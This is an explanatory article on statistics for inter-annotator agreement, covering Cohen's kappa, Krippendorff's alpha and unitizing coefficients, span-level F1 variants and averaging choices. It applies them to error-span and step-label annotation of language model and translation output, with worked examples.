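# Measuring inter-annotator agreement on error spans and step labels

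## What do annotators mark, and why is agreement on it hard to measure?

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who independently label the same material assign the same labels. Researchers who build datasets of human judgments report it as evidence that other people, given the same instructions, could reproduce the labels. The standard measures were developed for simple judgments, such as whether an utterance is a question or a statement. Feedback on language model output is often much more detailed. An annotator (a person, or a model where the text says so) may mark the eleven false words in a 400-word answer or judge every line of a mathematical solution.

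Annotators mainly produce error spans and step labels. An error span is a stretch of text that an annotator marks as wrong, usually with a category (such as a mistranslation or an invented fact) or a severity (mostly minor or major). Machine translation has two well-known schemes for marking error spans. MQM annotators record a category and a severity for each error, while ESA annotators record a severity for each error and an overall score for the text. A step label is a judgment, such as correct, neutral or incorrect, on one step of a solution or of an agent's run. To save effort, some projects use a single first-error label per solution, which identifies the earliest wrong step or records that there is none.

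Both kinds of data are used to train reward models, which learn from human judgments to score outputs. Those scores then guide another model's training or pick the best of several candidate answers. With only one judgment per answer, a wrong date in the third paragraph lowers the score of the whole answer, and the training signal doesn't show where the error is. Spans let developers apply the penalty near the date itself. Step labels let them train a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the whole output. These denser rewards require annotators to agree on where an error is as well as on the judgment itself.

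### Agreement on a fixed list of items

When two annotators mark the same steps as correct or incorrect, percent agreement is the share of steps on which their labels match. It is easy to compute, but Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* why it is hard to compare between projects. Two people who guess at random between two labels will match half the time, but with three labels they will match only a third of the time, so a scheme with fewer labels gets higher agreement by chance. A dominant label also raises chance agreement. If 95% of items carry one label and 5% carry the other, two annotators who assign labels at those rates without reading the items will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

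Chance-corrected agreement rescales the figure so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version for two annotators, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. It is the product of the rates at which A and B use "incorrect", plus the product of the rates at which they use "correct". The table applies this formula to two invented sets of 100 steps. The annotators disagree on ten steps in each set.

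| | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both label the step incorrect | 45 | 5 |
| Only A labels it incorrect | 5 | 5 |
| Only B labels it incorrect | 5 | 5 |
| Both label it correct | 45 | 85 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Kappa nearly halves because chance agreement is high when one label is rare. In such cases, Artstein and Poesio approximate kappa as the proportion of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. Here that is 5 out of 10, or 0.5, slightly above the exact value.

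Some statisticians call this a paradox, since the annotators agree on nine steps out of ten. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, disagree, giving the example of 5,000 patients, five of whom have a disease. If doctors cannot agree on which five, nobody should trust their diagnoses, however well they agree on the other 4,995. The same applies to error annotation, where the task is to find the few wrong steps. But as models improve and their errors become rarer, kappa can fall even though the annotators work as carefully as before, so a kappa from a dataset with 5% wrong steps is not comparable with one from a dataset with 40%.

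Krippendorff's alpha approaches the same problem from the side of disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the smallest worked example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Their twenty labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two of these labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442, which is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095, meaning the observers agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

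Krippendorff designed alpha for any number of annotators and for data with missing labels. Alpha also lets some disagreements count more than others, which basic kappa does not. That matters for step labels, since "correct" against "incorrect" is a worse disagreement than "correct" against "neutral". The result depends on the distance chosen between labels. For one set of numerical labels from four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 if any two different labels count as equally far apart, 0.815 if the labels are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as points on a scale with equal intervals.

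Alpha and Cohen's kappa calculate chance agreement differently, so they are not quite equivalent even with two annotators, unordered labels and no missing data, though James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes them as mathematically equivalent in that case. Kappa uses each annotator's separate label rates, while alpha pools all the labels. If a strict annotator flags 40 of 100 steps and a lenient one flags only 10, all of them among the 40, kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.20. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients for testing whether a labelling procedure would give similar results with different annotators, because the gap between strict and lenient people is part of what makes the procedure unreliable. They also see a use for kappa, because a verdict shared by a habitually strict judge and a habitually lenient one deserves more confidence than one shared by two like-minded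 judges. In practice the two coefficients usually differ little, and the difference shrinks as annotators are added.

### How high is high enough?

The usual thresholds for agreement come from content analysis, the social-science practice of coding texts into categories. Values above 0.8 count as good reliability, and values between 0.667 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Computational linguists adopted these thresholds in the 1990s and have aimed to meet them since.

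The convention for what counts as adequate agreement has weak foundations. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff was very cautious when he first stated the 0.667 boundary, and that he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale, on which anything above 0.6 is "substantial". Artstein and Poesio describe deciding what counts as adequate as "little more than a black art", and weighted distances between labels make it harder still, since a project can raise its alpha by choosing a distance that penalizes disagreements less. James notes that no thresholds are universally accepted, and that measures for spans and segments have no standard scale of interpretation.

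Everyday practice is looser than the rule suggests. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. Dataset builders frequently reported an agreement value without interpreting it, and tended to compute it on samples too small to support a firm conclusion. A threshold is of little use with such small samples. If kappa is 0.70 on a few dozen items, a confidence interval would show that the true value could easily be above or below the threshold.

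In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the agreement coefficients in a text-analysis program, Krippendorff separates stability (the same person repeats her own labels later), replicability (different people working apart produce the same labels) and accuracy (the labels match a trusted standard). Inter-annotator agreement measures replicability, so a high value doesn't show that the labels are accurate. Accuracy would be better to know, but trusted standards rarely exist, and where one does, there is little reason to pay annotators except to test them.

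Agreement shows that a result is reproducible, but not that it is true. Two annotators who both skip checking a citation will agree perfectly that an invented reference is fine. Artstein and Poesio compare them to witnesses who share a prejudice. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean careless work either, because, as Klie and colleagues note, some questions have no single right label. And agreement shows reproducibility only if the annotators work independently from written instructions. If they discuss hard cases and settle them by consensus, the coefficient goes up but no longer indicates what a new group would do.

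### When the annotators choose the units

Kappa and alpha, in the forms above, need a fixed list of items before labeling starts. Step labels usually meet this condition, because every annotator judges the same predefined steps. First-error labels fit this condition less well. If two annotators put the first error at steps 6 and 7, plain kappa counts that as the same amount of disagreement as if they had put it at steps 2 and 15.

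Error spans do not meet the condition at all, because each annotator decides where the units begin and end. Krippendorff calls this unitizing. The example used from here on is an answer 100 characters long. Annotator A marks positions 10–30 as a major error and 60–70 as a minor one. Annotator B marks 15–30 and 80–90, both as minor. Each range includes its first position but not its last, so 10–30 covers 20 characters.

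The obvious way to get a fixed list back is to treat every character as an item with the label "marked" or "unmarked".

| | B marked | B unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marked | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A unmarked | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 100 characters, both annotators marked the same 15 and left the same 60 unmarked, so percent agreement is 75%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

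These numbers are correct, but they are poor measures of agreement on errors. Mathet and colleagues list several problems with splitting a text into characters or words like this. Text that neither annotator marks inflates the result, even after chance correction. Adding 900 characters of flawless text to the example raises percent agreement to 97.5% and kappa to 0.53, although the annotators still disagree about the same errors. Small and large disagreements also become indistinguishable. A's first span starts five characters before B's, and this lowers agreement as much as if only one of them had marked a five-letter word as a separate error. Neighbouring errors merge, so one annotator's two adjacent spans look identical to another's single long one. Each character can also carry only one label, so an error nested inside a larger one can't be recorded unless the researcher invents a new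 label for each combination.

Counting whole spans instead of characters avoids some of this, but kappa requires the number of items that both annotators left unmarked, and for spans that number has no sensible value. A text of 100 characters contains 5,050 possible spans, nearly all of which no annotator would mark. The annotators may also mark different numbers of spans, so someone has to decide which of one annotator's spans correspond to which of the other's. Overlap scores address how close two spans must be to count as the same error, and coefficients for free-form spans need a new definition of chance agreement.

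Near misses are the most common problem, and they were familiar long before language models. People who divide texts into topics mostly agree on the bulk of each segment but differ over its edges. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two annotators who both split a 50-utterance conversation into two parts but place the boundary one utterance apart. Most readers would call the two divisions practically the same, and the annotators agree on 96% of the utterances. Yet chance-corrected agreement is only 0.65, just under the level for tentative conclusions, because boundaries are rare and an exact-match comparison gives no credit for being one utterance away.

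Texts that neither annotator marks are common when the model under study performs well. For these texts, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. When only one annotator marks something, kappa for that text is exactly 0, whether the mark covers a comma or half the answer. Researchers can drop the unmarked texts, score them as perfect agreement, or pool the characters of all texts before computing kappa. These choices can produce quite different figures from the same annotations, so a report of agreement needs to state which one the researchers made.

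### Four questions in one number

Agreement is hard to measure partly because a single coefficient for error spans may combine four judgments: whether there is an error, where it is, what kind it is, and how severe it is. Annotators can agree on one of these and differ on another. In the example, A and B both find the answer faulty. Both marked the stretch 15–30, but they disagree about where that error starts, and their second marks do not overlap. They recorded no categories, so their agreement on kind cannot be measured. Severity can be compared only on the one stretch both marked, which A rated major and B rated minor.

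Krippendorff's coefficients for ATLAS.ti follow a similar division. One measures agreement on whether a piece of text is relevant, others on which domain of meaning applies to it, and another on which code within that domain applies. Separate scores help whoever runs the project find the source of disagreement. Good agreement on location with poor agreement on severity suggests that the instructions didn't define "major" clearly, so retraining annotators to search more carefully would waste money. The reverse pattern suggests that annotators are overlooking errors or have different ideas of what an error is.

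The character-level kappa of 0.375 measures agreement only on location, so it counts all fifteen characters of the shared stretch as agreement. But a developer who weights penalties by severity would get a heavy penalty on that stretch from A's labels and a light one from B's.

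## How are overlapping error spans scored?

When researchers compare error spans, they usually ignore text that neither annotator marked. The most common score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If annotator A's marks are the reference, precision is the share of B's marks that match one of A's, and recall is the share of A's marks that match one of B's.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

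If each match pairs one of A's marks with one of B's, F1 equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of marks. Swapping the annotators swaps precision and recall, so F1 is the same whichever annotator is the reference. Precision and recall are still worth reporting separately. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks of annotators from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, with those of professional linguists. The WMT annotators had a precision of 62%, a recall of 12% and an F1 of 21%. Most of their marks matched a linguist's, but they made very few. Annotators who marked plenty of text in the wrong places could have the same F1.

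### Five scores for one pair of annotations

In the running example, A marked positions 10–30 (major) and 60–70 (minor), and B marked 15–30 and 80–90 (both minor).

| Measure | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match span F1 | 2 × identical spans / all spans | 2 × 0 / (2 + 2) | 0 |
| Any-overlap span F1 | 2 × overlapping pairs / all spans | 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) | 0.50 |
| Intersection over union, first pair | shared characters / characters in either span | 15 / 20 | 0.75 |
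| Character F1 | 2 × shared characters / all marked characters, counted per annotator | 2 × 15 / (30 + 25) | 0.545 |
| Character F1 with half credit | as above, but a shared character counts half if the severities differ | 2 × 7.5 / (30 + 25) | 0.27 |

Exact match requires the same start and end, so B gets no credit for a span that starts five characters late. Any-overlap matching counts two spans as a match if they share even one character, so the score would still be 0.50 if B had marked only position 29. Neither score measures how much the first two spans overlap.

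Intersection over union does show that, but only for one pair of spans. It gives the highest figure because it leaves out each annotator's second mark, which overlaps nothing. Character F1 includes those marks, so 30 of the annotators' 55 character-marks fall on shared text. Half credit then lowers the result because A rated the shared text major and B rated it minor. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the half-credit version to compare professional translators and credits it to the organizers of a 2023 WMT contest.

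The same spread appears in published results from three groups that measured agreement between human annotators on the WMT 2023 MQM data for English–German and Chinese–English translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports 0.51 for any-overlap F1 and 0.43 for a character-based score. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) reports between 0.37 and 0.42 with a partial-credit score. Riley and colleagues get between 0.31 and 0.35 with half credit for severity, using only the news texts. Differences in the selection of texts and annotators probably explain part of the gap, but stricter scoring rules gave lower figures, as expected. A reader who compared the first figure with the last without checking the measures might conclude that one project had much better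 annotators.

*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out another limitation of character F1: every pair of annotations with no shared characters scores 0, whether the second annotator marked one wrong comma or half the text. Near misses also score 0. In "the dogs barks", one annotator may mark "dogs" and another "barks". They noticed the same grammatical error, but every measure in the table counts this as total disagreement.

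### When do two spans count as the same error?

Some researchers compromise between exact match and any overlap by setting a minimum overlap, then compute span F1 as before from the pairs that reach it. The result depends on what they divide the overlap by. In *HiMATE* (2025), a system for judging translations, the overlap must cover a set proportion of both spans. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the overlap coefficient, which divides the overlap by the length of the shorter span, and requires at least 0.8. In one of its examples, a human marked positions 811–871 and a model marked 805–845. The spans share 34 characters and the shorter one is 40 characters long, so the coefficient is 0.85 and they match. Intersection over union for the same pair is 34/66, or 0.52.

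With a threshold of 0.8, the first pair in the running example would match under the overlap coefficient (15/15 = 1) but not under intersection over union (0.75). Span F1 would be 0.50 with the overlap coefficient and 0 with intersection over union. An annotator can also easily meet an overlap coefficient threshold by marking a very long span, because any shorter span inside it gets the maximum value.

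Scoring methods also differ in how many partners a span may have. One-to-one pairing matches each of A's spans with at most one of B's, while many-to-one pairing allows one span to match several. Perrella and colleagues illustrate this with the translation "The quick brown fox jumps", in which the reference annotator marks three errors ("The", "quick" and "fox") and the other annotator marks two ("The quick" and "fox"). One-to-one pairing with partial credit gives an F1 of 0.72, because "The quick" can match only one of the first two errors. The contests at WMT 2019 and 2020 matched each span to its best partner independently, which gives 0.88. The WMT 2025 formula compares characters without pairing spans, which gives 0.96.

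Perrella and colleagues chose one-to-one pairing because an MQM score depends on the number and severity of a translation's errors, so an annotator who merges two errors into one changes the score. Comparing only the marked characters can miss this completely. If one annotator marked "The", "quick" and "fox" as three errors and another marked every letter in them as a separate error, their character agreement would be perfect, but the second annotator's MQM score would count eleven errors instead of three. Perrella and colleagues don't claim that one-to-one pairing is always right. The number of marks matters much less to an editor who only needs to know which words to look at.

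Partial credit replaces the yes-or-no match with a proportion. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, needed this because the propaganda techniques in their news articles ranged from single words to whole sentences or longer. Their formulas are:

precision = (1 / number of B's spans) × sum of (shared characters / length of B's span)

recall = (1 / number of A's spans) × sum of (shared characters / length of A's span)

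The sums run over all pairs of spans with the same label. If we set labels aside, precision in the running example is (15/15)/2 = 0.50, recall is (15/20)/2 = 0.375, and F1 is 0.43. Because the sums include all pairs, recall can exceed 1 when one annotator covers the same error with two overlapping spans. Perrella and colleagues use the same proportions but allow only one partner per span, so recall cannot exceed 1. Both versions give an F1 of 0.43 for the running example.

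Scores also depend on whether overlapping spans must have the same label to match. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) calls a score hard if the categories must be the same and soft if any category will do. It also reports the soft score minus the hard one, which is small when annotators who mark the same text mostly give it the same category. In the running example, using severity instead of category, the soft partial-credit score is 0.43 and the hard one is 0, since the only overlapping spans have different severities. Da San Martino and colleagues found a large gap when they tested a model against the final annotations. Its F1 was 0.39 for finding the spans and 0.23 for also naming the right one of eighteen techniques.

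The word "soft" has a second meaning in this literature. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) uses it to refer to boundaries rather than categories, so its soft F1 gives credit for spans whose boundaries match inexactly. The paper pairs the spans of two law students one-to-one, choosing the pairs with the greatest total similarity. For the same annotations, the average F1 over its five labels was 0.57 when similarity was measured by spelling (edit distance) and 0.69 when it was measured by meaning.

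### Long spans and split errors

Overlapping spans are hard to score mostly because some annotators mark a whole sentence where others mark a word, and some record three errors where others record one. The table applies six scores, all of which ignore severity, to the running example and two new cases. In the "one long span" case, A's marks are the same as in the running example, and B marks the entire answer as one error. In the "split error" case, A marks positions 10–40 as one error, while B marks 10–20, 20–30 and 30–40 as separate errors.

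| Score (F1) | Running example | One long span | Split error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any overlap, one-to-one | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Any overlap, many-to-one | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial credit, one-to-one | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Partial credit, all pairs | 0.43 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Character F1 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

An annotator who marks the whole text hasn't located any errors, but any-overlap matching scores her higher than B in the running example, who found one of A's errors almost exactly. With many-to-one pairing, she gets a perfect score. Perrella and colleagues showed that any-overlap matching also rewards overlong spans from real systems. When they lengthened both ends of the error spans produced by four language models, exact-match F1 fell to nearly zero after a few characters and partial-credit F1 declined steadily, but any-overlap F1 rose. They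 concluded that any-overlap matching is unsuitable for comparing translation evaluators. Several months later, Popov and colleagues still used it as their main score, with one-to-one pairing. Any-overlap matching is less risky when both annotators mark spans of similar length, but a paper that uses it should at least report each annotator's average span length.

In the split error, A and B marked exactly the same characters, but A marked them as one span and B as three. Whether this difference matters depends on how the labels are used. If a developer gives each wrong character the same penalty, the two annotations produce identical training signals. If she gives each span one penalty, the answer receives three times the penalty under B's annotation. Character F1 suits per-character penalties, and one-to-one partial credit suits per-span penalties. Da San Martino and colleagues divide by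 the number of spans to penalize annotators who mark too many, but that doesn't help here, because each of B's three pieces lies wholly inside A's span and counts as fully precise.

Character F1 also gives long errors more weight than short ones. Suppose annotator A marks a mistranslated three-letter word and an awkward phrase of 60 characters. Character F1 is 0.98 if B marks only the phrase and 0.09 if B marks only the word, while any-overlap span F1 is 0.67 in both cases. The mistranslated word may well be the more serious error, and MQM and ESA weight errors by severity, not length. Perrella and colleagues object to the WMT scores of 2023–2025 for this reason.

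For 2026, WMT changed its main score to one-to-one partial credit. Major errors count four times as much as minor ones, and a pair whose severities differ gets reduced credit. This solves the length problem, but span scores from WMT contests before and after the change are not comparable.

### Averaging over many texts

There are two common ways to get one F1 score for a whole dataset. Per-text averaging (macro-averaging) computes F1 for each text and takes the mean. Pooling (micro-averaging) treats the dataset as one long text and computes F1 once. The choice can reverse a ranking because of texts in which nobody finds an error.

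Perrella and colleagues give a text an F1 of 1 if neither annotator marks anything and 0 if only one does. Da San Martino and colleagues set precision or recall to zero when the corresponding set of spans is empty, so a text that both annotators consider flawless scores 0. This choice heavily affects per-text averages but not pooled scores, because a text without marks adds nothing to the pooled totals.

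In a hypothetical set of ten answers, annotator A marks one error in each of four and none in the other six. A careless colleague marks nothing. A diligent one marks three of those four errors exactly, but also marks one false error in each of four answers that A left clean.

| | Careless | Diligent |
|---|---|---|
| Per-text average, unmarked texts score 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Per-text average, unmarked texts score 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
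| Pooled F1 | 0 | 0.55 |

Under the first rule, the colleague who did no work scores higher. This problem is realistic because between 19% and 77% of the texts had no marked errors in the translation datasets that Perrella et al. examined. When they deleted some of the models' error spans at random, pooled F1 fell, as it should, but the per-text average rose. They also re-ranked thirteen automatic evaluators on data from WMT 2025. With one-to-one partial credit, AutoLQA41 ranked last under pooling, with a recall of 6%, but first under per-text averaging. The language model Qwen3 235B dropped from first under pooling to tenth under per-text averaging.

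Pooling can let a few bad texts dominate the score, because one translation with forty errors counts as much as forty translations with one error each. This seems a smaller problem than rewarding annotators for marking nothing, and Popov and colleagues also pool their results. But when a dataset includes a few very poor texts, it is sensible to check how much the pooled score changes without them.

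Neither method shows directly how well annotators agree that a text is free of errors. Pooling ignores these texts, and per-text averaging mixes them with the rest. Kasner and colleagues therefore compute a separate score for texts in which at least one annotator marked nothing:

S∅ = 1 / (1 + number of marks made by the other annotator)

If neither annotator marked anything, S∅ is 1. If only one did, S∅ is 0.5 for one mark and 0.25 for three. A text in which one annotator finds a single doubtful comma therefore scores higher than one in which she finds ten errors, which seems reasonable. But S∅ ignores the length and severity of the marks, so a comma and an invented paragraph both give 0.5. It also favors annotators who mark little. Averaged over the texts it covers, S∅ is 0.80 for the careless colleague and 0.64 for the diligent one, so it is meaningful only alongside an F1 for the other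 texts.

Almaghout and colleagues handle the same problem by treating "no error" as a separate label and computing F1 for it. On the WMT 2023 translations, human annotators reached only 0.10 for this label, compared with an any-overlap F1 of 0.51 for the errors themselves. Almaghout and colleagues attribute the low score to the length of the texts. In a nearly perfect translation several paragraphs long, one annotator almost always marks something small that another does not.

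### How kappa and F1 are related

F1 has no term for unmarked text and no correction for chance, so it may look like a cruder measure than kappa. Hripcsak and Rothschild argued in 2005 that the two converge when unmarked material is plentiful. Let a be the number of characters that both annotators marked, b and c the numbers that only one of them marked, and d the number that neither marked. Kappa can then be written as

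κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

As d grows, kappa approaches 2a / (2a + b + c), which is character F1, because the terms without d become negligible and d cancels from the rest. In the running example, adding error-free text to bring the answer to 10,000 characters raises kappa from 0.375 to 0.544, while F1 stays at 0.545 whatever the length.

When the number of unmarked spans is very large, any reasonable guess at it gives a span-level kappa close to span F1, so researchers can report F1 and skip the guess. Character-level kappa can also be higher than span-level kappa on the same annotations. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), annotators marked personal information in court cases. Chance-corrected agreement on the type of information was 0.86 by character but 0.67 for spans with identical boundaries. Pilán and colleagues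 call the character figures somewhat optimistic because of the unmarked text.

Hripcsak and Rothschild's argument holds only when marks are rare. If two annotators mark 30% and 25% of a text at random, their expected character F1 is 2 × 0.30 × 0.25 / (0.30 + 0.25) = 0.27, half of what A and B achieved in the running example. If the text were ten times as long with the same number of marked characters, the expected F1 would drop to 0.03, which can be ignored. If each annotator marks half the text at random, the expected F1 is 0.50, which would be an impressive score on a long text with a few scattered errors.

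About 24% of the sentences in Da San Martino and colleagues' test articles contained propaganda, so a program that labels every sentence as propaganda has perfect recall, a precision of 24% and an F1 of 0.39. A trained language model scored 0.58. The program gets most of the model's F1 without reading the articles, but its kappa would be 0.

Any-overlap F1 needs a correction for chance more than exact-match F1 does, especially when annotators mark whole sentences. In the running example, a ten-character mark placed at random touches A's second span 21% of the time, and a forty-character mark touches it 66% of the time. A random ten-character mark would match that span exactly about once in ninety attempts. A rough correction is to move each annotator's spans to random positions many times, keeping their number and length, and to report the average F1 of these shuffled annotations beside the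 real one.

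## How do Krippendorff's unitizing coefficients correct for chance?

Krippendorff's unitizing coefficients calculate the chance level from the lengths of the spans, so they need no shuffling. Like ordinary alpha, each one equals 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement. They differ in what they count as a disagreement.

### From the 1995 coefficient to the 2016 family

Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, reviews earlier measures of agreement. One from 1950 compared only the number of units that two observers found, so two people who each marked five errors in completely different places would be scored as agreeing perfectly. A later percentage index ignored chance and could not handle partly overlapping spans of unequal length. Krippendorff published a chance-corrected coefficient for spans in 1995, but few researchers used it, which he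 attributes to its complexity.

Krippendorff offered a simpler version in the first printing of his 2013 textbook. Stéphane Bouvry, Yann Mathet and Antoine Widlöcher tested it on artificial annotations and found it insensitive to differences it should have reflected. Krippendorff withdrew it and posted a replacement section in 2014.

Krippendorff doesn't describe the flaw, but Mathet and colleagues published tests of the withdrawn version that show several. That version summed the squared lengths of the mismatched stretches. If two annotators gave different categories to the same 100 characters, the disagreement was 100² = 10,000. If one of them had also misplaced her span by 20 characters, the mismatch broke into stretches of 80, 20 and 20, and the disagreement fell to 7,200. In an example built from such spans, the coefficient was −0.287 when the annotators agreed on the positions and 0.107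 when they didn't. The coefficient also fell to 0 or below in simulations where each annotator missed about 30% of the spans.

The replacement adds up plain lengths, so the aligned spans in this example differ by 100 characters and the misplaced ones by 120. Krippendorff and the Caen group published the finished family together in 2016. Mathet, in *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ Focused on Categorization*, counts five coefficients in it. One of them, kα, measures agreement on a single category at a time. The other four cover all the annotations at once:

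| Coefficient | What it compares | Text that both annotators left unmarked | Distance between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uα | Whole spans and their categories | Ignored | Any |
| uα | Every stretch of text, marked or not | Counts as agreement | Same or different only |
| \|uα | Marked against unmarked text | Counts as agreement | None needed |
| cuα | Categories, where marks intersect | Ignored | Any |

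According to Mathet (2016), in the software manual *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum*, uα and cuα both equal ordinary alpha when every annotator labels every item on a fixed list. When labels are missing, the coefficients are no longer equal. For example, on four-observer data with missing labels, ordinary alpha is 0.743 and cuα is 0.715.

### Uα: comparing whole spans

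To get the observed disagreement for Uα, Krippendorff gives every encounter between the two sets of spans a difference:

- If two spans overlap, the difference is the number of characters that only one of them covers, plus the number they share multiplied by the distance between their categories (0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't, in the simplest case).
- If a span lies entirely in text that the other annotator left unmarked, the difference is twice its length.

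The observed disagreement is the average of these differences. In the running example, A marked 10–30 and 60–70, and B marked 15–30 and 80–90. If we ignore severity, the first pair differs by 5 characters. The second spans have no partners, and each counts as 2 × 10 = 20. The observed disagreement is (5 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 15.

Doubling the length of a lone span avoids a sudden jump in the penalty when two spans stop overlapping. Two ten-character spans that share one character have a difference of 18. If they were one character further apart, each would be a lone span with a difference of 20.

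The expected disagreement is how much two spans would differ if their positions were random. Krippendorff illustrates it with spans of 4 and 6 characters. One span slides past the other, a character at a time, from the point where they touch to the last point where they overlap, which gives 4 + 6 = 10 positions. Over all 10 positions, the unshared characters total 4² + 6² = 52 and the shared ones total 4 × 6 = 24. If the two spans have the same category, they differ by 52/10 = 5.2 on average. If they have different categories, the shared characters count too, and the average is 76/10 = 7.6.

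For spans of lengths a and b, with d as the distance between their categories, the average is:

(a² + b² + a × b × d) / (a + b)

Krippendorff does this for every pair of spans in the data, including pairs from the same annotator, then divides the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators. The running example has four spans (20, 10, 15 and 10 characters), which make six pairs. Ignoring severity, the numerators add up to 2,475 and the denominators to 165, so the expected disagreement is 15.

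Uα is therefore 1 − 15/15 = 0. A and B agree no better than chance because two of the three encounters are misses, even though their spans for one error nearly match. If severity counts, the 15 shared characters add to the first difference, because A rated them major and B rated them minor. Observed disagreement becomes 20, expected disagreement becomes 19.2, and Uα falls to −0.04.

Neither calculation uses the length of the answer. Uα would be the same if the four spans were in a text of 10,000 characters.

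### uα and |uα: comparing every stretch of text

For uα, every character of the text has a label, and "unmarked" counts as a label. The observed disagreement is the share of characters on which the labels differ, averaged over pairs of annotators if there are more than two. |uα reduces the labels to marked and unmarked. A and B left the same 60 characters unmarked, marked the same 15, and differ on the other 25, so the observed disagreement is 25/100 = 0.25.

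The expected disagreement comes from pooling the labels. Two annotators labelling 100 characters produce 200 labels, 55 of them marked and 145 unmarked. As in ordinary alpha, the expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ, except that some draws are excluded:

expected disagreement = (N² − sum of squared label totals) / (N² − sum of squared span lengths − U)

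Here N, the number of labels in the pool, is 200, and U, the number of unmarked labels, is 145. The numerator is the number of draws in which the labels differ, 200² − 55² − 145² = 15,950. The denominator is the number of permitted draws, 200² − (20² + 10² + 15² + 10²) − 145 = 39,030. The expected disagreement is 15,950 / 39,030 = 0.409, and |uα is 1 − 0.25/0.409 = 0.39.

With severity as the category, the pool holds 20 major, 35 minor and 145 unmarked labels. A and B now differ on 40 characters, including the 15 that both marked but with different severities. The observed disagreement is 0.40 and the expected disagreement 0.445, so uα is 0.10. Most of the drop from 0.39 is due to a single disagreement about severity. uα penalizes a disagreement between major and minor as much as one between major and unmarked, which is harsh if the main question is whether the annotators found the same errors.

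### Why a span is never paired with itself

The denominator excludes two kinds of draw. First, an unmarked character is never paired with itself, which removes 145 draws. Ordinary alpha has the same rule, so its denominator for twenty labels is 20 × 19 rather than 20 × 20. Second, a character in a span is never paired with itself or any other character of that span, so a 20-character span removes 20² = 400 draws.

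Krippendorff treats each span as a single decision and counts only matches between different spans as chance agreement. A span always matches itself, so including self-matches would make chance agreement appear high in data with a few long spans, even though these matches reflect only one annotator's decision to mark one long stretch. If a category occurs on only one span in the data, its chance agreement is zero.

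The length of the spans affects uα and |uα only through these excluded draws, which matter most for short texts with long spans. Suppose two annotators each mark half of a 100-character answer and disagree on 20 characters. |uα is 0.65 if each marked one 50-character span and 0.61 if each marked ten 5-character spans, even though the character counts are identical. In the running example, excluding only the draws that pair a character with itself would lower |uα from 0.39 to 0.38, almost the same as the character-level kappa.

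### One example, five values

Krippendorff demonstrates all four coefficients on one invented dataset. Two observers mark nine spans between them on a text of length 76 and give each span a value from 1 to 5. They agree completely on two pairs of spans, of lengths 15 and 5. In two other places their spans overlap by 5 but have different values (1 against 3, and 2 against 1). One observer also marks a span of length 3 that the other leaves out.

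| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Uα, values as unordered categories | 0.488 |
| uα | 0.343 |
| \|uα | 0.337 |
| cuα, values as unordered categories | 0.459 |
| cuα, values on an interval scale | 0.744 |

Uα is 0.488 because complete matches make up two of the five encounters. Setting all category distances to 0, so that only position counts, raises Uα slightly to 0.515. The observers therefore disagree mainly about where to place the spans, though they don't agree well on categories either.

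|uα shows the difficulty with location more directly. The observers disagree about whether text is relevant on 26 of the 76 units of length, and chance would produce a disagreement on about 39. uα is almost the same, although it also counts the two conflicts over category. Those conflicts raise the observed disagreement, but with five categories instead of one the expected disagreement rises too.

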